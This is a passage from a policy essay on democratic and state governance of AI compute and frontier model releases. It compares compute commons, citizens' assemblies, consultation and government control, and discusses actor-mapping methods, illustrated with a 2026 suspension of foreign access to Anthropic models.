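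Supporters reply that much useful work needs far less compute. Running an open-weight model takes a few dozen chips at most, so researchers with a small allocation can look for flaws in it or adapt it to a hospital's needs. The volunteers who built BLOOM used roughly a million GPU-hours on a French public supercomputer to train a model as large as GPT-3, which was then one of the best-known private models. Private models soon became much more capable, but BLOOM showed that a broad group could decide together how to build and license a large model.

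Some public machines are also large. JUPITER has more chips than that Amazon cluster, and the gigafactories should each have more than 100,000. No gigafactory will open soon, because EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) has deadlines that run to February 2027. By the time they do, private clusters will have grown too, and Europe will still depend on foreign chips that export rules could restrict.

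The greater difficulty is that larger facilities tend to give their users less control. Few groups of universities or start-ups could pay for a gigafactory, so the EU is turning to private consortia. Public bodies will get access in proportion to what they pay, and the consortia will keep control of operations. The public body that oversees each one must approve sensitive access agreements with foreign entities and major changes of ownership or purpose, but its only members are officials from the Commission and the states that helped pay. Gigafactories are the best reply to the objection about size, but governing them this way weakens the claim that these machines are a commons.

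### Why not leave it to officials and scientists?

A second objection is that officials and scientists nearly always run publicly funded compute, which suggests that governance by users isn't practical or perhaps even desirable. Officials answer for the budget, and scientists can tell whether a proposal makes sense. Users have an interest in voting themselves more hours, and a board of existing users could keep out newcomers, who wouldn't have a vote.

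The risk is real, but it also applies to officials and scientists. Expert reviewers may favour projects like their own, and a ministry may favour whatever supports its industrial policy. A board with seats for current users, rejected applicants and members of the public could reduce both problems. Taxpayers' representatives could keep control of the budget and security rules, while the board allocated the computing hours.

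Many American universities run "condo" clusters, in which research groups pay for part of a machine, get priority on that part and share any idle time with others. Committees of researchers often help to set the rules. These users have paid for their share and can usually meet in person, as many of Ostrom's farmers could. A national programme with thousands of users has neither advantage, so success on a campus is only weak evidence that governance by users would work nationally.

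NAIRR could test user governance with little effort, because it will soon have an elected user board. NSF could let that board propose how to divide compute hours when demand exceeds supply, and agree to adopt the proposal unless NSF vetoes it and publishes its reasons. That would move this one decision from L1 to L2 on the Democracy Levels scale. EuroHPC could let its user group require the governing board to investigate an alleged imbalance and reply in public. Neither change would give users control of a budget, and officials could reverse either one if a few large institutions came to dominate the user bodies.

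### Local hearings on data centres

People who live near a planned data centre sometimes have more legal power over it than the scientists who would use it. In many places an elected council must approve the building, usually after a public hearing. The council can refuse permission or set conditions on things such as noise, building height and, in some places, water use. Residents can often challenge the decision in court. Residents' power is seldom final, because a higher authority may be able to overrule the council, as ministers can in England.

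Residents' power to stop a data centre concerns land and local resources. A planning decision does not normally cover which companies will rent the chips, whether a university will get time on them or what models anyone will train there. Once the data centre is open, the owner can change customers without another hearing. NAIRR's users, by contrast, can comment on how the machines are used but have no say over where they are built.

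*Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) argues that even the local power often works badly. Public hearings tend to reward the loudest voices, and they may come after officials and developers have in effect made the main decisions. Water use and strain on the grid are local, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Verhulst and Chwalisz want citizens' assemblies to consider the conditions for a project early, including how to share its benefits.

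An assembly of this kind could ask for compute as one of the benefits. A town might agree to host a site if the owner reserved some GPU-hours each year for the local college and hospital, and let residents help choose the projects. The owner could refuse, and the council might have no legal right to reject the building for that reason. But an owner that needed a permit quickly would have a reason to negotiate, and a signed contract could still bind it after the hearing.

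## What participation costs and gains compared with state control

Supporters of state control object mainly that wider participation in decisions on compute and model releases takes too long, that outsiders can't handle secret evidence, and that a panel or a users' board can't make anyone obey. Critics of state control object that a government answers only to its own voters, while its decisions can cut off access for people in other countries.

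### Time

*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) favours a mix of expert and public control but also sets out the case for leaving urgent decisions to experts. AI develops faster than democratic bodies deliberate, and some decisions cannot wait. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, governments ordered lockdowns on the advice of epidemiologists without waiting for public deliberation.

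One common measure of AI progress, from the testing group METR, is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(10/4), or roughly 5.7, in ten months. If the best model could manage ten-hour tasks at the start, its successor could manage 57-hour tasks at the end.

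| Process | Duration | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Government access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | 1.2-fold |
| NTIA's consultation on open weights, from request to report | About 5 months | 2.4-fold |
| Canada's Gen(Z)AI assembly | 7 months | 3.4-fold |
| Commission that drafted Brazil's AI bill | 240 days | 3.9-fold |
| French climate convention, October 2019 to June 2020 | About 8.5 months | 4.4-fold |
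| EU Code of Practice, from opening session to final text | A little over 9 months | 5-fold |

These figures apply the pace of 2026 to earlier processes, one of which had nothing to do with AI. If task length doubled every seven months, which fits the years from 2019 to 2025 better, it would rise only 2.7-fold in ten months. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a model that can work five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous. Still, a group that spends nine months on a particular model will probably reach its conclusion after a more capable model has replaced that one.

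Organisers can't shorten these processes much without losing some of the participation. Members of the French convention met for seven sessions, and the organisers gave them a summary of more than 1,000 suggestions from the public. Ter-Minassian reports that the members had too little time to consider the suggestions thoroughly. Brazil's commission held seminars and public hearings during its 240 days, but the Senate did not pass the bill until December 2024, after another committee had extended its deadlines several times and made 85 amendments.

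However, the comparison with a 30-day review is partly unfair, because the review decides one case while the other processes produce general rules or advice. Governments are also slow to write rules. President Trump abandoned one draft of his executive order in May 2026, and the version he signed in June cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The framework the order called for was still unpublished four months later.

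Supporters of participation propose that the public help set standing rules in advance and leave individual cases to officials. For example, a citizens' assembly might spend eight months deciding that if a model can break into hospital systems unaided, nobody may publish its weights until hospitals have had 60 days to repair those systems. This slow deliberation would happen once, before any company was waiting for a decision, and officials would then test each new model and apply the rule within days.

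This works only if the rule lasts. Suppose the best model can manage ten-hour tasks when the assembly first meets, and the assembly decides to regulate models that can manage tasks longer than 50 hours. If task length doubles every four months, the first such model arrives about nine months later, just after the assembly has finished. Within a couple of years, the rule might cover models that nobody considers special anymore. A rule that names the harm to prevent would last longer, with a technical body updating the tests for that harm. Anthropic's draft bill takes this approach by letting a judge halt a model that poses a threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The company chose that number, but an assembly could have chosen it, since the choice requires no knowledge of how the model works.

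A rule about harm leaves more to officials' judgement, and a vague one could return the whole decision to them. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by giving an assembly's rule and the records of past cases, such as GPT-2 and Fable 5, to several separate teams of officials and comparing their decisions. If the teams often disagreed, the rule would be too vague to bind anyone. If they agreed on old cases but could not apply the rule to new ones, the assembly would have to meet more often than its supporters expect.

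### Secrecy

Outsiders cannot judge a danger properly without seeing the evidence, and some of that evidence has to stay secret. But officials can also use secrecy to keep outsiders away from questions that involve no secrets. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the question of who may use frontier models is quietly moving from open politics into national security. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice.

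#### What a developer could publish

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage risk, except where openness would increase risk or do disproportionate commercial harm. They would share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what these promises could mean before a large training run begins.

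A company could publish when it expects to do a training run, how much compute it will use and how capable it expects the model to be. Schools, job centres and testing bodies could use the notice to prepare. Competitors might learn something about the company's costs and plans. That has to be weighed against the benefit to others, though the location of the largest data centres is hard to hide anyway.

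Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, because a full public description could show attackers where to look. The government would also receive the details, including which of five standard security levels the company had reached.

Outsiders could also check these facts against each other. Suppose a company announced a training run of 10^26 operations in one month on 20,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster performs only about 2 × 10^25 operations a month, by the estimate in the first section. A member of the public could see that one of the three numbers was wrong without learning anything secret about the model.

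#### The precedent of encryption

US export controls on encryption show that a government can publish a threshold without publishing how it assesses the danger. The limit is a key length. A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. In the 1990s American companies could readily export products with 40-bit keys. The government later raised the limit to 56 bits, which made trying every key take about 65,000 (2^16) times as long. The National Security Agency kept secret how quickly it could break such keys.

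Because the export limit was public, outsiders could test whether it made sense. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. This showed that products that obeyed the rules gave customers abroad weak protection. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail products with keys of any length, after a one-time technical review. Exporters of some products still have to send technical details to the Commerce Department and the NSA, but they can generally ship to most customers 30 days later.

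The government had also asked outsiders for advice. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council reported on encryption policy. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and had heard classified briefings, and they concluded that the public could reasonably debate the policy without the classified material. Officials could no longer say that the committee disagreed with them only because it lacked classified information.

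AI is harder to regulate this way, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but a model's ability to attack computers depends on its tools, its instructions and the tester's skill. Developers could also tune their models to a published test, as De Mooy warns. The precedent supports publishing the kinds of ability that lead to a review and the consequences, but it doesn't show that officials could safely publish the test itself.

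#### Outsiders in a secret court

When a question depends on secret facts, a government can let a few outsiders with security clearances take part. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, and for decades it normally heard only from the government. Since 2015 the law has required it to keep a list of at least five independent people who can argue as "friends of the court". It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate.

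Friends of the court have had mixed results. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, one of the first to serve, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search intercepted messages for information about Americans. The court disagreed and approved the procedures, but ordered the FBI to report certain searches. In 2018 the court again heard from friends of the court on the FBI's searches and ruled against the government, partly because the FBI was not keeping the records that the law required. An appeal court upheld the ruling on the records in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. The public did not learn of the 2018 and 2019 rulings until October 2019, a year after the first of them.

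The court appointed nobody to argue the other side when the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. A friend of the court might not have found them, since the errors lay in the FBI's files rather than in its legal argument. But outsiders can't correct mistakes in a proceeding unless they are let in, and the judges decide when to do that. Friends of the court also have no right to appeal.

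Executive Order 14409 could allow something similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, its process lets officials share their assessments of models with developers and researchers where appropriate. A better arrangement would give a few outsiders with security clearances the right to see every designation, object in writing, and take disagreements to someone other than the NSA director.

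Security clearances would suit a citizens' assembly less well. Vetting would exclude foreign nationals and probably many people with debts or criminal records, and others would refuse to let investigators look into their lives. The assembly would no longer mirror the population. It could instead work from public material, while a few cleared advisers read the secret material and told members whether it undermined their conclusions.

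An experiment could test how much classified evidence affects these decisions. Two similar panels would consider the same past cases, one with the classified evidence and the other with a public summary. If they usually reached the same decision, officials could not reasonably cite secrecy as a reason to exclude the public. If they often disagreed, the case for leaving such decisions to people with security clearances would be much stronger.

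### Enforcement

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's models offline by sending a letter. A citizens' assembly has no such power, so its decision takes effect only if someone else acts on it. This could be a state that turns the decision into law, a company that has agreed by contract to follow it, or whoever controls the chips an AI company needs.

States have given the clearest examples so far. The Irish parliament put an assembly's recommendation on abortion to a referendum, while the French government weakened many of its climate convention's proposals. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has some force because the AI Act backs it. Even a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse when a government runs it. Ropes & Gray warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and partner lists under Executive Order 14409.

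A contract can work without a new law, but it binds only those who sign it. Frazier's council would depend on federal purchasing, and the independent supervisors that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would depend on an agreement among laboratories.

Control of compute could reach companies that would not sign anything. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that would use it:

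- **National regulation.** Companies would report large training runs in advance, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run and later the release. A company that refused would not be allowed to gather enough advanced chips for a frontier model.
- **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set safety standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits.
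- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found to meet its standards. This borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
- **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs together at highly secure sites.

Each institution would offer access to chips in return for cooperation. The threat to withhold them is serious partly because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. It is also serious because the essential suppliers are in only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

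None of the four institutions includes a body of citizens, and most of the power in Belfield's scheme would lie with governments. But the scheme could add a citizens' assembly, which might decide how much risk the agency's standards should allow. The agency would check whether each country met the standards, and the chip suppliers would enforce them. A country that ignored the assembly's decision would then face serious consequences, as long as the five suppliers remained willing to enforce the standards.

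One technical measure in the paper could give outsiders more direct control. A chip could be built to slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed digital certificate, and the design could require several parties to approve its use. If a citizens' body were one of these parties, a developer could not start a large training run without its consent. Belfield mentions such features mainly as a way to disable smuggled chips, and does not suggest giving citizens a signing key. Doing so would also carry a risk, because someone who stole the key might be able to shut down a data centre that hospitals relied on.

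Belfield acknowledges several objections to the chips agreement. It would give countries a stronger reason to smuggle chips or make their own, and like the nuclear treaty, it would divide the world into countries allowed a powerful technology and countries denied it. It could also worsen relations with China, which would probably stay outside the agency. Such a system would also take a long time to set up. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

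Companies can also rent chips in another country and use them remotely. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop buyers from using remote access to get around its controls, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, which relays The National. A system that checks a chip's location would not catch this, because only the customer is in a different place. Regulators would also need reports on who was renting large amounts of computing time, and Belfield includes such reporting among the duties of national regulation.

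The objection about enforcement is currently strong, since no published case shows a developer giving up a profitable release because a participatory body told it to. One such case would weaken the objection considerably, provided no government was threatening the company at the same time. The first real test may be a contract to follow such a body's decisions, because a company could sign one now and a court could later decide whether the company had to honor it.

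### Effects abroad

When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, people in other countries had no vote on the decision and no right to appeal it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Fortune reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said his department had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Nobody in the negotiation was responsible for representing anyone else's interests.

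The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that the suspension made real the threat of a "kill switch", which people had often raised in the months before. The Council cites Nicolas Guillou as another example of American power over foreign users. Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services because the United States sanctioned him. The Council adds that hosting an American service in a French data centre would not protect its users, because the provider could still turn it off.

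#### What governments and firms did

Several governments first tried to get their access back. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom and the EU lobbied for exemptions. At the G7 summit in Evian, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to three diplomatic sources in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Macron had already talked to Amodei about the options and met him and Altman at the summit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The G7 Research Group says Macron expected progress within weeks.

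The United States lifted the controls two weeks after the summit but kept the power to restore them, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU resumed its talks with Anthropic and sent a delegation to the United States to plan a regular dialogue on technology. Until the EU regained access to Mythos, its substitute was GPT-5.5-Cyber, another American model. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be included in the process so that all would apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

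Other leaders talked more about independence. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. The French AI and Digital Council called for public bodies to favour European suppliers and Europe to reserve part of its public supercomputers for its own frontier research.

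The suspension did not cause all of this. The EU launched its "tech sovereignty" programme at the beginning of June, before the directive. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, many of which must have begun earlier. The suspension gave supporters of these projects a better argument. Independence will still take years, since the EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology from abroad, according to Fortune (2026).

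Businesses had more immediate problems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality. Legion, the legal technology company with staff in Canada, went to court. The head of government affairs at Cohere, the Canadian developer, told Axios that governments were working with American suppliers where they could and building alternatives where they couldn't. Cohere sells such alternatives, so it had a reason to describe the market that way.

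#### Did cooperation bring influence?

Many governments also moved closer to the United States. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Singapore, signed a declaration on AI supply chain security, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they will set up joint working groups, and that the European Commission and three European countries were expected to sign the following week.

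The next day the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, which adds licensing requirements for exports of AI technology to five countries. UA.News lists them as Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand. Signing the declaration did not give Singapore a veto, and there is no public sign that it was consulted, though it may have been warned privately. The United States may also have had good grounds to suspect smuggling through Singapore's data centres.

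Kerry thinks the United States will lose trust abroad because of such decisions. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Obama's reassurance to Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens alarmed people in other countries. His administration later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

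Participation at home would not necessarily help people abroad. Frazier's council would consist of 100 Americans, who might be just as willing as their government to keep a powerful model from foreigners. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would include the people affected, but no government would have to obey it. Most bodies that can enforce a decision are national, so including everyone it affects usually means giving up some power to enforce it.

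The United States could make a modest improvement by promising to notify its partners before it cuts off a model and to give them a chance to reply. Its next restriction would show whether the promise had any effect. If partners were warned and the terms changed after they objected, membership of such a group would bring real influence. If they learned of the restriction from the company, as they did in June, they would have a stronger case for building their own systems.

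### The five positions compared

Entries marked E in the table are based on evidence, meaning a documented event or a rule in force. Entries marked A are based on argument, because nobody has yet tried the arrangement on decisions about AI compute or releases.

| Position | Time | Secrecy | Enforcement | Effects abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government control | Stopped a model within hours, but took months over its own rules (E) | Can use intelligence that no outsider sees (E) | Can compel companies under its own law (E) | Cut off foreign users who had no vote or appeal (E) |
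| Developers and technical bodies | Could update tests every few months (A) | Know the model but not the state's intelligence (E) | Developers can stop themselves; outside reviewers cannot yet stop them (E) | A developer chooses which foreign organisations get early access (E) |
| Stakeholder consultation | Takes about five to nine months from request to final text (E) | Could work from published thresholds, as the encryption debate did (A) | Depends on the authority that keeps the decision (E) | Foreigners may comment, but few did so on open weights (E) |
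| Citizens' assemblies | Take seven months or more (E); could set rules in advance (A) | Could rely on a few cleared advisers (A) | Need a government or company to act, and some have not (E) | A global panel could include those affected, but could not compel anyone (A) |
| Compute commons | Users could agree allocation rules before requests arrive (A) | Could report how much compute each project uses without revealing its content (A) | Members could refuse time on their own machines, but not on private ones (A) | Most countries depend on chips that another state can restrict (E) |

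## How scenarios and maps represent actors in different countries

A government has to know who a decision would affect before it can warn them. Researchers try to identify these people with actor maps, which list those involved in a decision and record what each can do about it, what each stands to gain or lose, and where each can complain.

A scenario describes conditions that might hold in the future. To test a map, an analyst changes one condition, such as the form in which a developer releases a model, and fills in the map again for the same actors. Because only the condition has changed, the entries that differ show whose power or interests depend on it.

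The test only covers the actors on the list, so anyone the analyst forgot will seem unaffected under every condition.

### Five actors and one suspended model

This example is illustrative, although parts of it resemble the events of June 2026. A developer in Country A has built a frontier model, and a ministry there decides whether foreigners may use it. A hospital in Country B uses the model to check its software for security flaws. Country B is a middle power with an AI regulator and a market worth selling to, but no frontier developer. In Country C, another company publishes open-weight models.

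In the table, the three release columns give each actor's power first and then its exposure.

| Actor | Open weights | Gated release | Foreign access suspended | Route of appeal during a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, Country A | Can act only before publication; takes the blame for later attacks | Can approve or refuse users; has to defend its choices | Can cut off foreigners by order; may lose allies' trust | Needs none; answers to its own legislature |
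| Developer, Country A | Makes one choice, then loses control; gives up some fees | Can grant and withdraw access; shares the choice with the ministry | Must comply; loses foreign customers | Can negotiate with the ministry, or sue on limited grounds |
| Hospital, Country B | Can keep a copy if it has the chips; attackers can have one too | Can apply for access; may wait while others repair their systems | Can only look for a substitute; loses its tool | Can ask its own government for help, or pay to sue abroad |
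| Regulator, Country B | Can set rules for the hospital but can't recall the model; must deal with misuse at home | Can set conditions for selling in Country B; relies on the developer for information | Can't restore access; must oversee a hurried switch to other systems | Can ask its diplomats to protest |
| Open-weight developer, Country C | Can build on the model; loses some customers to it | Can't build on it; keeps customers who are refused access | Can offer a replacement; loses any use it made of the model itself | Has none of its own, but may not want one |

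The hospital's position changes most. After an open release, it can keep a copy of the model that no ministry can withdraw, though attackers may have the same model. Under a suspension, it loses access to the model, and nobody in Country A has to listen to it. The company in Country C may benefit from tighter controls on Country A's model, which gives it a reason unrelated to safety to welcome a suspension. The regulator in Country B can tell the hospital how to use the model while the hospital has access, but it does not decide whether the model is released.

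Routes of appeal also depend on the form of release. After an open release, an appeal can't achieve much because nobody can recall the weights. Under a gated release, the hospital can ask the developer to reconsider a refusal, but no independent body has to review the refusal.

The analyst can then suppose that the hospital can't get the few dozen chips a frontier model may need. In that case, open release helps the hospital only if a local company can host the model. The hospital then depends on chip exports, which the government of Country A may also control.

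### What disappears when each country is one actor

Many international comparisons give each country a single row. Doing that here would reduce the map to three entries: Country A suspends access, Country B loses it, and Country C gains customers.

A map with one entry for the United States would leave out the dispute inside Country A. Anthropic contested the reason for the June directive while obeying it, but the map would show only a country protecting its security.

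A country-level map would also omit unequal treatment inside Country B. Suppose that after two weeks the ministry lets Country B's cybersecurity agency use the model again. The map would show that Country B had regained access, even though the hospital was still waiting.

Losses and gains can also cancel out in a national total. If the suspension costs Country B's hospitals €10 million and its software companies earn an extra €10 million from services built on Country C's open model, the total is zero and Country B looks unaffected, despite the hospitals' loss.

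The merged actor also seems to have every route of appeal that any of its members has. Country B's foreign minister can call the ministry in Country A, so the map shows that Country B can complain. The hospital can complain only through its government, which may prefer to use its influence on something else.

Representing a country as a single row is reasonable for some questions. To predict whether Country B will sign a treaty or restrict trade in return, an analyst mainly needs to know what its government wants. But a single row shows little about who inside the country loses from a suspension.

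### Maps of laws and national policies

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed legal map of middle powers, breaks countries down into individual provisions. It draws on official sources in 19 countries and territories and the European Union, and covers provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, it records who has to do what, and with what legal force.

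Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on what it found. The regulator in Country B, which can study a model but has little power over its release, is therefore fairly typical.

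Schwab and colleagues also recorded confirmed absences, which let readers distinguish a country with no rules from one that nobody had checked. They marked an area as absent only after a researcher had searched every type of source and an outside expert had seen the results and pointed out no missing instruments. South Africa had no instruments in any of the four areas, and its government had withdrawn a draft national AI policy in April 2026.

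The results still depend on what counts as one jurisdiction. France's own instruments do not cover the reporting of serious incidents, but EU law that applies directly in France does. A map of French legislation would therefore differ from a map of the law in force in France. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU scores best partly because some of the categories come from the EU's AI Act.

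The map's main weakness for compute and model release is its narrow scope. It leaves out national security and defence because governments often act in these areas through unpublished documents. It also leaves out policies on access to compute, since it covers only policies for reducing risk. It excludes the United States and China because they host the frontier developers. The map can describe what Country B's regulator may do, but not the order that cut off the hospital or any plan to give the hospital its own computing time.

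*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger unit, a jurisdiction's whole portfolio of official laws, strategies, programmes and guidance. It compares seven countries and the EU on whether these instruments address serious risks, protect the people affected, and are backed by institutions able to carry them out. This avoids judging a country by its best-known law. A country that relies on detailed voluntary guidance, for example, might appear inactive if only statutes were counted.

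The framework describes each jurisdiction's supercomputers, private clusters and cloud services as background but awards no points for them. This keeps a rich country from scoring well just because it owns more chips. It also means that two countries with identical policies would score the same even if one could lose its compute through a foreign export order. The framework assesses governments' written policies but not whether they enforce them.

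### Scenarios that change who is in charge

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates the same twenty mechanisms for controlling a finished model while people use it, such as an off-switch, under four arrangements that differ in who has the authority to use them: regulation by one country, an agreement between countries, self-regulation by the industry, and control by cloud platforms and marketplaces. Under each arrangement, a mechanism can be a main lever, a supporting tool, irrelevant, or blocked because the arrangement lacks something the mechanism needs.

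| Mechanism | One country | Agreement between countries | Industry | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting use by location | Lever | Lever | Irrelevant | Lever |
| Checking account holders' identity | Lever | Supporting | Supporting | Lever |
| Switching a model off | Lever | Supporting | Supporting | Lever |
| Tests of ability that others can verify | Supporting | Lever | Supporting | Supporting |
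| Levers among all twenty mechanisms | 7 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

A government would need the first three mechanisms to suspend foreign access, and a country acting alone can use all three. Countries acting together rely more on verification, because they can set up a shared authority whose checks they all accept. A map of formal powers alone would not show that a mechanism's importance depends on who holds it.

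However, the column for one country covers very different governments. Country A can order the developer to stop serving foreigners everywhere, but Country B can only control what the developer sells within its territory, which doesn't help a hospital that wants its access back. Ansari rates how ready the mechanisms are from the products of four American providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), so the two countries start from unequal positions. Because the matrix lists tools instead of people, it has no row for the hospital's loss.

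Belfield treats the four institutions described in the previous section as scenarios. He notes that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. This focus makes enforcement easier, but it encourages analysts to treat everyone else as background.

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. Scenarios like these help a government test its own policies, but they are less useful to a foreign hospital, which would want to start from its own dependence on a frontier model.

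#### Playing the actors

In a role-playing exercise, participants make the decisions instead of an analyst. The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Britain and the United States developed from 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

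Players form four teams, two representing the United States and China and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and decides what AI research to fund. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing and can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

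In many of the games, companies sided with their own country's government and stressed safety to officials, while often giving it a lower priority internally. Spying and the theft of model weights were common. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and to trust, but good outcomes nearly always required some coordination.

Some of these patterns may come from the game's design. A game with two rival states and two companies makes a division into national blocs likely. Taiwan came up often because of its chip factories, but it had no team in the four-team format, so its people's future depended on what the American and Chinese players did. An ally that loses access, a hospital and a regulator in a middle power had no team either. The game could not show what actors without a team would do, however often people played it.

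Facilitators could test whether Country B needs its own team by running the same opening ten times with that team and ten times without it, then comparing how often players restricted foreign access and how quickly they restored it. If the results hardly differed, the game without that team would be good enough for studying restrictions on foreign access.

### A survey, an inventory and a Dutch city

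*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi survey, experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can change their own ratings. The experts rated 24 risks, how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk, and how responsible each type of actor was for dealing with it.

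The experts rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, typically giving them 4 or 5 out of 5 for almost every risk. They assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated affected people's responsibility at only 2 or 3 for most risks, because these people have little power to reduce them.

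Saeri and colleagues also used two scenarios, one in which organisations add no new safeguards and one in which they take practical, affordable measures. On average, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 per cent in the first scenario and 12 per cent in the second. They rated the severity of harm separately for each scenario but rated vulnerability and responsibility only once, so the survey can't show whether better safeguards would protect users more than developers.

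The actor types don't distinguish between countries. "AI governance actor" covers both the ministry in Country A and the regulator in Country B, although only the ministry can stop the model. The survey also groups data suppliers with compute suppliers. A high rating for governments' responsibility therefore doesn't show how much of that responsibility a middle power could carry out.

Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, maps participation itself. The unit is a project, and each of the 131 in the inventory had to have a documented way for affected people, their representatives or front-line workers to influence decisions about an AI system. A project can involve people at several stages:

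| Stage | Projects with documented participation |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Participants often helped define the problem or oversee the system but rarely helped build the model. This fits the wider pattern of a few companies making the main technical decisions, though many of the projects concern local or public services rather than frontier models.

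The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. Mushkani warns that the inventory is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, so they could easily have missed a project in Indonesia that published only in Indonesian. A country's count depends on how much its projects publish and in which language, as well as on how many exist.

In participatory system mapping, people who know a system from different positions map it together. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this method in a Dutch city that uses software to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The eight participants were city staff, members of civil society organisations, and ombudsmen, who handle residents' complaints against the city. Through interviews, surveys and workshops, they compared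 the city's public register of algorithms with what they knew about the system.

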